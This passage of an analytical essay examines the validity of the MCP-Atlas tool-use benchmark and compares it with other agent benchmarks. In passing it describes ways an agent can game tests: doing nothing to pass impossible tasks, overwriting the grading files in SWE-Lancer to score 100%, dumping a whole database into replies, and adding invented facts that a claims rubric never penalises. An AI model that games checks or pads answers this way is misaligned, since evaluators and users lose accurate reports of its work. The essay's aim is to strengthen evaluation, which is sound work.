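|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 89.6% | 82.2% | 71.2% | 18.4 points |
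| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.5% | 79.1% | 63.2% | 26.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 90.6% | 78.2% | 61.8% | 28.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.6% | 76.8% | 61.1% | 27.5 points |
| GLM-5.1 | 88.5% | 75.6% | 59.0% | 29.5 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.2% | 75.3% | 56.4% | 33.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 70.6% | 48.9% | 38.3 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.8% | 40.2% | 27.1% | 28.7 points |

The strictest threshold, 0.90, is close to conjunctive scoring. A model that completely misses one claim fails any task with fewer than ten claims, and only 4% of tasks have more than ten. On tasks with five to nine claims, a model can still pass if it gets half credit on one claim and full credit on the rest. Its pass rate at 0.90 is therefore roughly the share of tasks on which it got everything right. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's answers that pass at 0.75 fall short of 0.90, compared with 13% of Muse Spark's.

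Bandi and colleagues reply that the threshold is "a reporting decision rather than a scoring decision", since the coverage scores are the same at any threshold. They also argue that rankings are largely stable. The rank correlation between the 0.50 and 0.75 results is 0.965, where 1 would mean an identical order. In the first version of the paper, which compared 13 models at 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85, every correlation was above 0.98.

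This is good evidence that the threshold hardly affects the broad order. Claude Haiku 4.5 comes last at all three thresholds, so the threshold doesn't matter to someone choosing between it and Muse Spark. However, the 20 models' pass rates run from 40% to 82%, so the correlation must depend mostly on the large gaps. Among the top six, the rank correlation between the 0.50 and 0.75 results is only 0.14. Their pass rates at 0.50 are all within about two points of one another, so much of the change in order could be chance. The six are in the same order at 0.75 and 0.90.

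Changing the threshold affects the gaps between models more than their order. GPT-5.5 is 0.6 points ahead of Muse Spark at 0.50, 6.9 points behind at 0.75 and 14.8 points behind at 0.90. In the first version, Bandi and colleagues could say that only models with overlapping margins of error changed places, but the margins of these two models don't overlap at 0.75. Muse Spark therefore clearly beats GPT-5.5 on the leaderboard, which uses the 0.75 threshold, even though the two are effectively tied when answers only have to be half right.

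Bandi and colleagues also point out that scores drop less between thresholds of 0.50 and 0.75 for Muse Spark (7.4 points) than for Claude Haiku 4.5 (15.6 points), and say a well-behaved measure should show this pattern, with larger drops for less capable models. But GPT-5.4, in seventh place, drops by 16.6 points, more than the weakest model. Between 0.75 and 0.90 it loses another 21.7 points and falls to eleventh. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.5, all OpenAI models, have the three largest drops in that range.

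One possible explanation is that these models more often get part of a task wrong. Another is that they write shorter answers and leave out intermediate facts, like the two dates in the AssaultCube task. The first would be a difference in competence and the second mostly a difference in style. A stable ranking is consistent with both, because every threshold uses the same equally weighted claims, and a model that loses marks for brevity will tend to lose them at all three. Someone could find out which is right by reading a sample of the answers that scored between 0.75 and 0.90 and recording whether each missing claim was wrong or unstated.

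## How much of tool use do the tasks cover?

A better threshold would change how Scale scores its 1,000 tasks, but not what a model has to do in them. A test developer would start by defining "tool-use competency", because whether the tasks leave out anything important depends on what the term includes.

### How often do benchmarks define what they measure?

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They used a keyword search and an OpenAI model to narrow these to 522, and 29 experts removed the ones that didn't qualify. The experts then answered a fixed set of questions about each remaining paper, such as how its authors defined the ability being tested, chose the tasks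 and scored the answers.

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they measured, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, meaning the ability has many possible definitions or no clear one. In 61.2% of the benchmarks, the ability was a composite of several others, such as "agentic capabilities", which includes recognizing what the user wants and producing structured output. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity.

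These percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest. Pairs of reviewers coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024, just before benchmarks built on MCP began to appear. But even if the percentages were far off, contested definitions would still be very common.

The first of Bean and colleagues' eight recommendations is to define the ability precisely, say which aspects the benchmark leaves out, and measure any sub-skills separately. Another is to choose tasks that represent the whole range, for instance by random or stratified sampling, instead of taking whatever is easy to get. They add that a small, well-sampled set of tasks can be more valid than a large one. This matters for MCP-Atlas because its main advantage over rival benchmarks is its size.

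### A blueprint for tool use

Bandi and colleagues put "tool-use competency" in the title of their paper. The first version comes closest to defining the term when it lists what the tasks emphasize: finding tools, filling in their inputs precisely, coordinating several servers, and basing the answer on what the tools return.

Other researchers use the term more broadly. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, adopt a description of tools as functions that pull information from an outside source or push it there. They also describe a benchmark, MultiCAT-Bench, that gives a model credit for making no call when it doesn't need one. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* that early benchmarks checked whether a call had valid syntax and inputs, later ones whether the model completed a whole task, and some recent ones whether it followed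 safety rules and operating guidelines while doing so.

Test developers list the parts of an ability in a content blueprint to check that a test samples each one. The skills researchers test as tool use suggest a blueprint with eleven parts. In the table, "scored through the answer" means that a mistake lowers the MCP-Atlas score only if it makes the final answer worse.

| Part of tool use | Example of a failure | Treatment in MCP-Atlas |
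|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to use a tool | Searching the web for 12 × 12 | Half covered: every task needs tools, so none tests holding back |
| Finding the right tool | Looking for sales data in the chat archive | Scored through the answer; logged |
| Filling in the inputs | Giving a date in the wrong format | Scored through the answer; logged |
| Ordering the calls | Requesting a route before looking up the address | Scored through the answer; logged |
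| Recovering from errors | Repeating a failed call unchanged | Scored through the answer; logged |
| Changing records | Cancelling the wrong booking | Omitted |
| Asking the user for clarification | Guessing which of two customers called Smith the user means | Omitted |
| Keeping to permissions | Issuing a refund that company rules forbid | Omitted |
| Knowing when to stop | Quitting halfway, or searching on after finding the answer | Quitting early is scored through the answer; going on too long is only logged |
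| Reporting the results | Giving a total in the wrong currency | Scored directly |
| Keeping costs down | Making 90 calls where 4 would do | Logged only |

MCP-Atlas scores one part of tool use directly, covers several others through their effect on the answer, and has no tasks for three. Those three are among the parts where a failure can do the most damage. Overwriting a price list, for example, does more damage than misreading a price for one user, because everyone who relies on the list gets a wrong figure until somebody notices.

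Bandi and colleagues disclosed most of this. Their first version listed among its limitations that the tasks were single-turn and read-only and that inefficiency carried no penalty. It excluded creating records, sending messages and modifying files to protect the live services and keep results reproducible. Bean and colleagues recommend this kind of statement, but a reader who sees only the leaderboard may miss it.

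The limits still appear to hold. The May 2026 version no longer describes the tasks as read-only, but it doesn't report any new tasks that change records. The scoring couldn't verify such a change anyway, since a model can write "I have updated the file" without having done so. The new version also leaves out conversations in which the model asks for clarification, deferring them to future work. A model that reaches the limit of 100 calls can still get credit for a partial response. The models took between 27 and 194 seconds per task on average, and the difference had no effect on their scores.

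Scale tried to vary the tasks, but mainly by subject. Task writers first chose servers freely, and Scale later asked for tasks that used the neglected ones. Server use is still uneven. The web-scraping service Oxylabs is needed in 155 tasks and the file system in 133, compared with 48 for Slack and 40 for Google Workspace. But using the servers more evenly wouldn't balance the kinds of action tested. People use Slack largely to send messages, while a model doing a read-only Slack task can only find them.

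The checklist narrows the content further by requiring that the correct answer not change over time. The tasks therefore can't include questions about today's exchange rate or whether a shop is open now, although such questions are among the most obvious reasons to give a model tools.

### What other benchmarks contain

Five other benchmarks sample parts of the blueprint that MCP-Atlas leaves out or covers only indirectly.

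τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, use a second language model to play the customer. The model under test can look things up and change the company's records, but it must follow a written policy. In the phone company's tasks, the customer has tools too. If the customer has no mobile data, the model may have to ask them to check whether airplane mode is on, because it can't see or touch the phone itself.

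*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* focuses on function calls. It compares the structure of each call with an acceptable answer and tests whether a model refrains from calling a function when none is suitable. Some conversations leave out a required input, which the model should ask for instead of inventing. According to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a guide to running the test, the fourth version added web search and a memory that the model can read and write.

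Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) complained in *MCPMark* that existing MCP benchmarks mostly involved reading. Their 127 tasks also involve creating, updating and deleting data, such as reorganizing a folder or editing a database. Each task starts from a prepared state, and a script inspects the state the model leaves behind. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) introduced Toolathlon, whose long tasks span 32 applications and 604 tools. The best model at the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of them. Wu and colleagues classify the tasks in MCP-Universe, the fifth benchmark, as "read-heavy".

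| Benchmark | What the model does | What decides success | What it adds to the content of MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (279 tasks) | Serves a simulated customer under a company policy | Mainly the final state of the records | Changing records, talking to the user, keeping to permissions |
| BFCL | Writes function calls, alone or in a conversation | The structure of the call, or the resulting state | Holding back, asking for missing inputs, direct scoring of inputs |
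| Toolathlon (108 tasks) | Completes long jobs across several applications | A script for each task | Changing records, longer sequences of calls |
| MCPMark (127 tasks) | Creates, edits and deletes items on one of five services | A script that inspects the final state | Changing records, longer sequences of calls |
| MCP-Universe (231 tasks) | Mostly looks things up on 11 servers | Programs, some of which fetch the current answer | Answers that change over time |

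No benchmark in the table covers the whole blueprint. MCPMark has no systematic distractors, according to Bandi and colleagues, so it tests tool choice less severely than MCP-Atlas does. MCPMark's instructions also average 289 words, so a model has little to clarify. τ²-bench gives the model only 12 or 13 tools in each domain, and all its tasks are customer service.

The omitted parts can make a large difference to performance. Barres and colleagues ran the phone company's tasks both with the model controlling everything, including the customer's phone, and with the model having to guide the customer through the steps on the phone. Success fell by about 20 percentage points when the customer was involved, although the underlying faults were the same. This shows that a model that can solve a problem with tools may still fail when it needs a user's help to solve it. The models were from early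 2025, and newer ones do much better in this domain, so the size of the gap has probably changed.

Adding such content introduces new sources of error. The simulated customer is a language model and sometimes departs from its instructions. In the older retail tasks, Barres and colleagues found errors by the simulated customer in 40% of conversations, and critical errors in 12%. In the phone company's tasks, where the customer's tools restrict what it can do, the figures were 16% and 6%. A model may therefore fail a task because the simulated customer made an error. MCP-Atlas avoids this kind of construct-irrelevant variance by having no customer, but it underrepresents the construct as a result.

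### Measuring coverage by tool sequences

A blueprint shows which parts a benchmark includes, but not how much its tasks differ from one another. To measure that, *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) reduces each task to the ordered list of tools in its reference solution. Two airline tasks that both require finding a customer, finding a booking and cancelling it count as the same, even if the passengers and their stories are different.

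They then calculate how varied the lists are. One measure is the edit distance between two lists, which is the total for the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. Inserting or deleting a tool adds 1. Replacing a tool adds 0.33 if the new one does a similar job, 0.66 if both tools read or both write, and 1 if one reads and the other writes. They also calculate what share of the runs of two to six consecutive tools in the benchmark are distinct. If a benchmark contains 200 runs of two tools but only 50 different ones, the share for that length is 25%.

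Benchmark authors usually write a scenario first and work out the tool calls afterwards. The TASTE method starts with the tool calls. A simple statistical model generates thousands of tool sequences, and a language model judges which ones could plausibly arise in practice. The method groups 2,000 candidates by similarity, picks a representative of each group, and has a language model write a task around it. Finally, it makes the tasks harder, for example by making the customer vague or uncooperative, or by adding a decoy such as a fully booked flight on the right route.

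Keren and colleagues used TASTE to build a new version of τ²-bench with the same three domains. The average edit distance between tasks rose by up to 124%, and the share of distinct runs rose by up to 111%. Scores mostly fell, sometimes by a lot. In one comparison on airline tasks, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each solved 72% of the original tasks, but Claude solved 64% of the new ones and Gemini solved 34%.

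The new tasks are harder as well as more varied, so the fall in scores doesn't show that the original scores were high because the original tasks were too alike. The added difficulty may explain the whole fall. Keren and colleagues found that success on their airline and retail tasks was 36% to 55% lower after the hardening step than before it. Gemini 3 Flash's total fall from the original benchmark in those two domains was 32% to 53%. Isolating the effect of variety would require comparing the original tasks with varied tasks of similar difficulty.

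Another of their results is more relevant to MCP-Atlas. They split the new tasks into halves by the balance of reading and writing, and performance was 43% lower on the half with more writing. Those tasks may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a read-only benchmark leaves out some of the harder work.

Anyone could apply these measures to the public half of MCP-Atlas, since Scale publishes the reference solutions. The measures would show how many tasks repeat the same pattern, such as a search followed by a database query. With 220 tools, most lists of tool names would probably be unique, so the weighted distance would be more informative than a count of distinct lists. Replacing one tool with another would add at most 0.66 to the distance between two read-only solutions.

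A benchmark can have varied tool sequences and still represent real work badly, because plausible sequences can be rare in practice. TASTE uses a language model to judge which sequences are plausible, and doesn't check them against records of what people ask for. A list of tool names also can't show whether the model should have asked the user a question first. A developer needs the blueprint to find parts of tool use that the benchmark misses, and something like TASTE to find repetition within the parts it covers.

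### Scoring efficiency

The number of calls alone is a poor measure of efficiency, because an extra call may be wasted or a sensible check. In *Beyond Task Success*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate useful calls from the rest. Their benchmark, TAE-Bench, came out in November 2026 and has 191 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and code. In a typical task, the model audits an expense claim by comparing a spreadsheet with photographed receipts and a reimbursement policy.

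For each task, several people worked out a solution independently. The team combined their work into an evidence graph, a network of the facts, intermediate results and final states that support the answer. A call is effective if it is the first to produce something in the graph, or if a later effective call uses its output. Other calls are redundant, repeated or errors. For one solved task:

- effective interaction rate = effective calls / all calls, not counting the final submission

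A model's overall rate is the average over the tasks it solved. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both got the right answer, but two of Sol's three calls were effective (67%), compared with two of DeepSeek's fifteen (13%).

Liu and colleagues tested 27 models with the same harness and tools. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each solved 28 of the 43 tasks that required some strategy, such as inferring an unstated rule. Astra averaged 26 calls per task with an effective rate of 52%, while Kimi averaged 62 calls with an effective rate of 34% and processed about five times as much text. A buyer would not see these differences from accuracy alone.

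Efficiency also takes more than one number to measure. Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra each solved 138 of the 148 routine tasks. Astra made fewer calls per task (14.7 against 18.6), and a larger share of them were effective (82% against 72%). But Terra processed about a third less text, probably because it tended to make two calls at a time and so needed fewer rounds. Which model is more efficient depends on whether the user pays for calls or for text.

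The effective rate has its own validity problem. If a model reads a total from a receipt and then confirms it with a second tool, the second call earns no credit, even though a user auditing expenses might want that check. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs can miss useful exploration, and that matching the graph doesn't prove that the model used the evidence. The overall rate also covers only solved tasks, so two models' rates are based on different tasks unless the comparison is limited to tasks both solved.

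Mixing efficiency into the MCP-Atlas pass rate would be a mistake. A combined score would let an efficient model make up for wrong answers, and readers couldn't tell whether efficiency or the pass rate had changed. Reporting efficiency beside the pass rate would follow Bean and colleagues' advice to measure sub-skills separately, and it would be easy because Scale already logs the calls.

### What should the score be called?

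A narrow test can be valid for a narrow claim. People accept that a written driving test doesn't measure steering because it isn't presented as a test of driving ability. On Kane's approach, a more modest claim needs fewer assumptions. MCP-Atlas has no booking or deleting tasks, but this matters little to a firm that wants a model to answer staff questions from its documents and databases. The benchmark's gaps are serious for a firm that wants a model to process invoices, because that model has to change records, stay within spending limits and ask about a missing order number.

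Bandi and colleagues defend single-turn tasks as a way to isolate "core tool-use competency". Results are easier to attribute to the model because a simulated user's mistakes can't affect them. But this defense assumes that asking the user a question is not part of that competency, and a model that guesses which record to delete instead of asking has arguably failed at tool use.

Their case for read-only tasks is more practical, and stronger. If models can edit live services, each model's changes alter the test for the next one. MCPMark solves this by resetting the environment after each run, but each of its tasks took three to five hours of expert work. At that rate, 1,000 tasks would take 3,000 to 5,000 hours. Leaving out tasks that change data is a reasonable way to make a large benchmark feasible, provided that the score's name reflects the omission.

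The tasks would support the name "read-only question answering with multiple tools". The pass rate is the share of self-contained, fixed-answer questions that a model answers well enough when it has suitable tools among distractors. It doesn't show that the model used those tools to find the answers.

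## Does a pass mean that the task was done with the tools?

A pass on MCP-Atlas should mean that the model used the tools to find what the user asked for. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for this kind of claim. Outcome validity means that the benchmark records a success exactly when the model completed the task, so a judge that rejects a correct answer violates it. Task validity means that a model can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. A question that a model can answer from memory violates this second condition, even if the judge grades the answer accurately.

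### How often do experts disagree with the official verdict?

An audit published in July 2026 compared the official verdicts of four tool-use benchmarks with those of human experts. Three annotators read the record of what the model did as well as its final answer, and an adjudication step resolved their disagreements. They spent 89 hours on 496 tasks, or about 11 minutes per task. Their verdicts differed from the official ones on 92 tasks (18.5%).

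| Benchmark | Basis of the official verdict | Model audited | Tasks | Verdicts the experts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail | Final state of the records, plus checks on what the model told the customer | Kimi-K2.6 | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | Claims rubric, marked by a judge | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | Structure of the calls, plus the state of a simulator | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
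| LiveMCPBench | A judge, using criteria that a language model writes | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

The 18.5% depends on how many tasks the auditors took from each benchmark, so the rate for each benchmark is more useful. For MCP-Atlas, 12 errors in 89 tasks are compatible with a true error rate of about 8% to 22%.

The effect on the pass rate depends on the direction of the errors. If all 12 were false passes, meaning the model passed without having done the task, the official pass rate on these 89 tasks would be 13.5 percentage points too high, or the same amount too low if all 12 were false failures. With six of each, the pass rate would be correct even though more than one verdict in eight was wrong.

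In τ²-bench, eight of the 11 errors were false failures and three were false passes, so the official score was 4.5 points too low. In one false failure, the customer cancelled two reservations and asked what the remaining flights cost. The model correctly answered $708, but the benchmark required the string "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. The auditors list this example under retail, although it is an airline task. In one false pass, the customer wanted to return two orders, and the model handed the conversation to a human without calling the return tool. The benchmark passed it because the rubric didn't explicitly require a return and the database hadn't changed.

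The auditors tested only one model on each benchmark, so these rates may not hold for other models. A model that writes terse answers might get more false failures on MCP-Atlas, and one that makes things up might get more false passes. If so, the errors would distort the differences between models' scores as well as the overall level of the scores.

The auditors also have an interest in the outcome, because they introduce a rival benchmark, Tool-Veritas, in the same paper. In Tool-Veritas, programs first check the state that the model leaves behind. For a task that involves moving a meeting, for example, a program could compare the calendar entry's date and time with the required ones. A language model judges only qualities that a program can't check. Experts agreed with 401 of 420 Tool-Veritas verdicts (95.5%), and all 19 disagreements were false failures. But the tasks and most of the models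 differed from those in the audit, so the comparison doesn't show that state checks caused the better agreement. τ²-bench also checks the final state, and experts still rejected almost a tenth of its verdicts.

Errors in the Tool-Veritas results were also uneven across models. Officially, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 66 of the 70 tasks and GPT-4o mini passed 58, a gap of 11 percentage points. The experts passed the same 66 for Sonnet but 64 for GPT-4o mini, which reduced the gap to 3 points. False failures accounted for six of the eight tasks in the official gap.

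State checks wouldn't help much with MCP-Atlas. Its tasks are read-only, so a correct solution doesn't change any records that a program could inspect.

Programmatic checks also vary a lot in quality. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) covers benchmarks in which a model operates websites or a desktop. Reviewers looked only at tasks that models had officially failed, and counted a failure as wrong if the check had rejected good work or the task itself was broken. They judged 10 of 57 failures wrong in OSWorld, 5 of 23 in WebArena, 3 of 23 in VisualWebArena, and none of 24 in WorkArena, which inspects fields in business records. Human reviewers are fallible too. Two groups of people agreed with each other on 85.6% of 104 cases, which included all those on which two AI judges had disagreed. So some verdicts that experts reject in audits like these may have been right.

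### How much do the verdicts change from run to run?

The July audit included 23 complete evaluations of the same model on LiveMCPBench with the same settings. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. They varied about as much as they would have if each of the 95 tasks had been an independent draw with a 69.4% chance of passing, which would give a standard deviation of 4.7 points.

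These figures shouldn't be applied to MCP-Atlas. In the LiveMCPBench setup, a language model wrote new criteria for each task on every run, so the same work could be marked more strictly on one run than on another. The judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model than the one the benchmark's developers recommend. The model being tested also redid the tasks on each run, and the auditors didn't separate changes in its work from changes in the marking. MCP-Atlas keeps its claims fixed, which removes the variation caused by changing criteria, but the judge and the tested model's work can still vary.

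### How accurate is the MCP-Atlas judge?

In the first version of their paper, Bandi and colleagues compared their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with human annotators. Three annotators marked each claim in a random sample of 100 tasks, using the same rubric as the judge. The judge agreed with the annotators' majority verdict 78% of the time.

The 78% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the judge would have agreed with people by chance. If people considered 70% of the claims fulfilled, a judge that marked every claim as fulfilled would agree with them 70% of the time. On the other hand, some of the disagreements may have been between "fulfilled" and "partially fulfilled", which differ by only half a mark.

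Even a fairly accurate judge can misgrade many tasks, because each verdict combines several judgements. Take a task with five claims where a model needs four to pass. Suppose the judge never gives half marks, is equally likely to be wrong about true and false claims, and makes its errors independently. The table shows how often answers of different quality would pass.

| Claims the answer really satisfies | Correct verdict | Passes if the judge is right 90% of the time | Passes if it is right 78% of the time |
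|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | Pass | 92% | 70% |
| 4 of 5 | Pass | 69% | 46% |
| 3 of 5 | Fail | 14% | 21% |
| 0 of 5 | Fail | Under 1% | 1% |

The first row is the chance that at least four out of five judgements are correct. For a judge that is right 90% of the time, this is 0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or 0.92. Under these assumptions, judge errors cause good answers to fail far more often than they cause very poor ones to pass, so they would mostly lower the scores of strong models and narrow the gaps between them.

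The real judge can't be as inaccurate as the last column assumes. If it were 78% accurate, a flawless model would pass 70% of five-claim tasks, 79% of four-claim tasks, and no more than 79% of tasks with any other number of claims. Yet Muse Spark passed 82.2% of all tasks in May 2026. By then the judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which may be more accurate. It may also be more lenient, and so accept more true claims and more false ones.

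It is also doubtful that scoring errors are independent. If a claim in the rubric is wrong, every correct answer loses the mark for it on every run, and a better judge would only apply the mistake more consistently. Bandi and colleagues concede that some claims can be recovered only under ambiguous readings of the prompt, so even a perfect model could lose marks.

### Do other judges give the same scores?

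In the May 2026 version, Bandi and colleagues had three judges mark the answers of all 20 models. These are the pass rates for six of the models.

| Model | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 82.2% | 79.1% | 79.6% | 3.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.1% | 75.1% | 74.5% | 4.6 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.2% | 75.8% | 76.4% | 2.4 points |
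| GLM-5.1 | 75.6% | 72.8% | 75.2% | 2.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.6% | 68.5% | 69.9% | 2.1 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2% | 37.1% | 38.7% | 3.1 points |

Each of the 20 models' pass rates varied by between 2.1 and 4.6 points across judges. Gemini, the judge used for the leaderboard, gave the highest mean pass rate, at 65.4%, and GPT-5.4 gave the lowest, at 62.3%. A uniform difference like this shifts the scores without changing the ranking, and the ranking was mostly stable. The largest change in rank was for Claude Opus 4.7, which came second under the Gemini judge, third under GPT-5.4 and fifth under Claude Opus 4.6. Bandi and colleagues sensibly advise readers to treat small differences near the top as uncertainty about the evaluator.

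The published pass rates show no sign that judges favour models from their own developer. The Gemini judge's pass rates were on average 2.3 points higher than the mean of the other two judges' across all 20 models, and 2.4 points higher for the four Google models. The Claude judge was, if anything, slightly harsher on Anthropic's models than on the rest.

The judges could have similar pass rates without passing the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 791 tasks under one judge and 745 under another, so those two judges disagreed on at least 46. They could have disagreed on 150, if most of the disagreements cancelled out in the totals. The share of tasks on which all three judges gave the same verdict would be more informative, and Scale could calculate it from the marks it already has.

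Agreement between judges is also evidence of reliability more than of validity. All three marked the same final answers against the same claims, without access to the tool calls. They could agree perfectly and still pass a model that had used no tools. In their checklist for benchmark developers, Zhu and colleagues ask for evidence of a judge's accuracy, self-consistency and agreement with people. Comparing three judges doesn't test self-consistency, which requires the same judge to mark the same answers again.

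### What can a model pass without doing?

The best-known false passes in tool-use testing come from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer asks to change a ticket that can't be changed under the airline's rules, and the model should refuse. The benchmark counted such a task as a success if the records were unchanged at the end. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o that tried to help the customers had scored 35% on the airline tasks.

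Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven. In SWE-Lancer, a test of software engineering, an agent could overwrite the files used to check its work and score 100% without solving any tasks.

Researchers have since repaired part of τ-bench. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a page from a leaderboard for AI agents, lists 24 of the 50 original airline tasks as having known problems. Some have incorrect answer keys, and others have keys that contradict the airline's policy. Princeton HAL also offers a cleaned version with the other 26 tasks. Its reasons for excluding tasks don't include that an idle agent would pass them, so some of the remaining tasks may still reward doing nothing. The same flaw caused the false pass that the July 2026 auditors found in τ²-bench, where the model never returned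 the orders.

An agent that does nothing would score zero on MCP-Atlas, because a blank answer satisfies no claims. This is an advantage of claims rubrics. However, a model may know or guess the claims without using the tools. Task writers had to choose questions that a model couldn't answer from its training data alone, but a task can follow that rule and still be passable from memory. Suppose three of a task's four claims are well-known facts and the fourth is in a company database. A model without tools can't answer the whole question, but it can state the three facts, which gives a coverage of 0.75 and a pass.

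The obvious check is to run the models without tools. Bandi and colleagues report no such run, although it would take few resources compared with the ordinary evaluation. Evaluators would give each model the same 1,000 prompts with no tools, tell it to answer as fully as it can, and have the usual judge mark the answers. If the models passed 2% of the tasks, memory and guessing could explain very little of their normal scores, but a pass rate of 30% would make the name "tool-use competency" hard to justify.

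For results in between, subtracting one pass rate from the other isn't enough. For example, a hypothetical model might pass 80% of the tasks with tools and 15% without them.

| | Passes without tools | Fails without tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes with tools** | 14% | 66% |
| **Fails with tools** | 1% | 19% |

The 66% of tasks that the model passed only when it had tools are the best evidence of successful tool use. The 14% is ambiguous because the model could have answered from memory but may have looked the facts up anyway, as a careful assistant should. The harness's records would show whether it did. Excluding every task that the model can pass without tools gives a corrected pass rate of 66/85, or 78%. The correction barely changes the score here, even though the model could pass 15% of the tasks from memory. It would be larger for a model that passes many tasks from memory and few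 with tools.

Each model needs its own baseline, because some can recall more than others. A few repeated runs would help separate recalled answers from lucky guesses. Success on questions about the invented data that Scale loaded into its databases would be especially suspicious, because a model could hardly answer them correctly unless it had been exposed to the benchmark.

Changing the stored data would be a more direct test on those servers. If someone changed a campaign's start date in the database from June to August and updated the claim to match, a model that read the database would answer August, while one repeating a remembered answer would answer June. For Wikipedia, a harness could return an altered copy of a page instead.

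### What happens to false statements in a good answer?

A claims rubric lists only what an answer must contain, so it doesn't penalize invented additions. In the task about the shooting game AssaultCube, a model could give both years and the difference correctly, then make up a claim that the game has ten million players. It would still get full marks, because no claim in the rubric covers the number of players. A user who copied that answer into a report would be worse off than one whose model had left out a date.

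Padding an answer can also raise its score. A model that can't determine which of two figures the user wants can give both, and the judge can credit the one that matches the rubric. Zhu and colleagues found an extreme case in τ-bench, where an agent that put the whole database in its reply would pass 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks. The MCP-Atlas judge might reject an answer that openly contradicts itself, but its instructions contain no rule about extra or conflicting statements.

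Soni's *ToolFailBench* distinguishes three failures that a single score can hide: a model may skip a tool it needs, call the tool but ignore the result, or add unsupported information after the call. MCP-Atlas has labels for some of these failures, including one for answering without tool calls and one for stating facts that no tool returned. But Bandi and colleagues apply the labels only to failed answers, those with coverage below 0.75, so they can't tell how often a passing answer contained an invented fact.

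One remedy would be to have a second judge check passing answers against the tool results. The judge could split each answer into statements and mark each one as supported by a tool result, correctly calculated from tool results, or unsupported. The benchmark would then report the share of unsupported statements next to the pass rate. Some unsupported statements would be harmless, such as the remark that Paris is in France, so a strict rule against them would penalize ordinary helpful remarks.

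Showing the judge more evidence doesn't guarantee better verdicts. The LiveMCPBench judge was given the record of tool calls as well as the final answer, yet experts in the July audit rejected more of its verdicts than of any other benchmark's. The judge was a small model using improvised criteria, so a better one with a fixed rubric might do well, but someone would first have to compare its verdicts with people's.

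### What if the tools themselves are wrong?

Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, checked whether benchmark tools work as described. They turned each tool's description into an executable contract, a list of conditions that a program can test. For most tools, the program then recorded the state of the environment, called the tool, and compared the new state with the description. They audited 34 tools in four benchmarks and confirmed defects in seven tools and one grading method.

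The clearest case is MedAgentBench, in which a model works with simulated patient records. When the model sends a request to change a record, it receives the message "POST request accepted and executed successfully", but no record changes. A model that checked its work afterwards would find the change missing. The designers chose this behavior and disclosed it in their paper, but the model isn't told. The grader then uses the success message as its evidence that the request went through. The benchmark's success rate for actions, which ranged from 0% to 71% across 12 models, therefore measures whether models wrote the right request. That is reasonable to measure, but it doesn't show that a model updated a patient's record.

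τ²-bench has a tool that adds mobile data to a phone line. According to its description, the line must be active, but someone had disabled the code for that check. The auditors' program added 40 GB to a suspended line, and the tool billed the customer $80. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers the fault. To see whether the scoring would catch it, Bellibatlu and colleagues altered 1,120 solutions so that the model tops up a suspended line. τ²-bench gave full marks to all of them. After the auditors repaired the tool, it failed all of them. This proves that the scoring can reward the wrong behaviour, although nobody knows how often models take such a path.

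In AgentDojo, a security benchmark, at least 5 of the 25 tools that change data didn't work as described. One is supposed to remove a canceled event from the calendar, but the event still shows up in searches. The true number may be higher. When the auditors planted faults in tools, their program missed most of them, usually because none of its test calls triggered the fault. Results from the other benchmarks can't be used to estimate a defect rate, because the auditors already knew of defects in some and hand-picked the tools in others.

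Bellibatlu and colleagues did not audit MCP-Atlas. Its tasks don't require changes to records, so missing changes matter little there. A defect they found in MM-ToolSandbox is closer to what could go wrong in MCP-Atlas. One of MM-ToolSandbox's tools accepts a sort order for a list but ignores it. A model that asks for the newest payments first could take the top entry and report the wrong payment, even though its tool call was correct.

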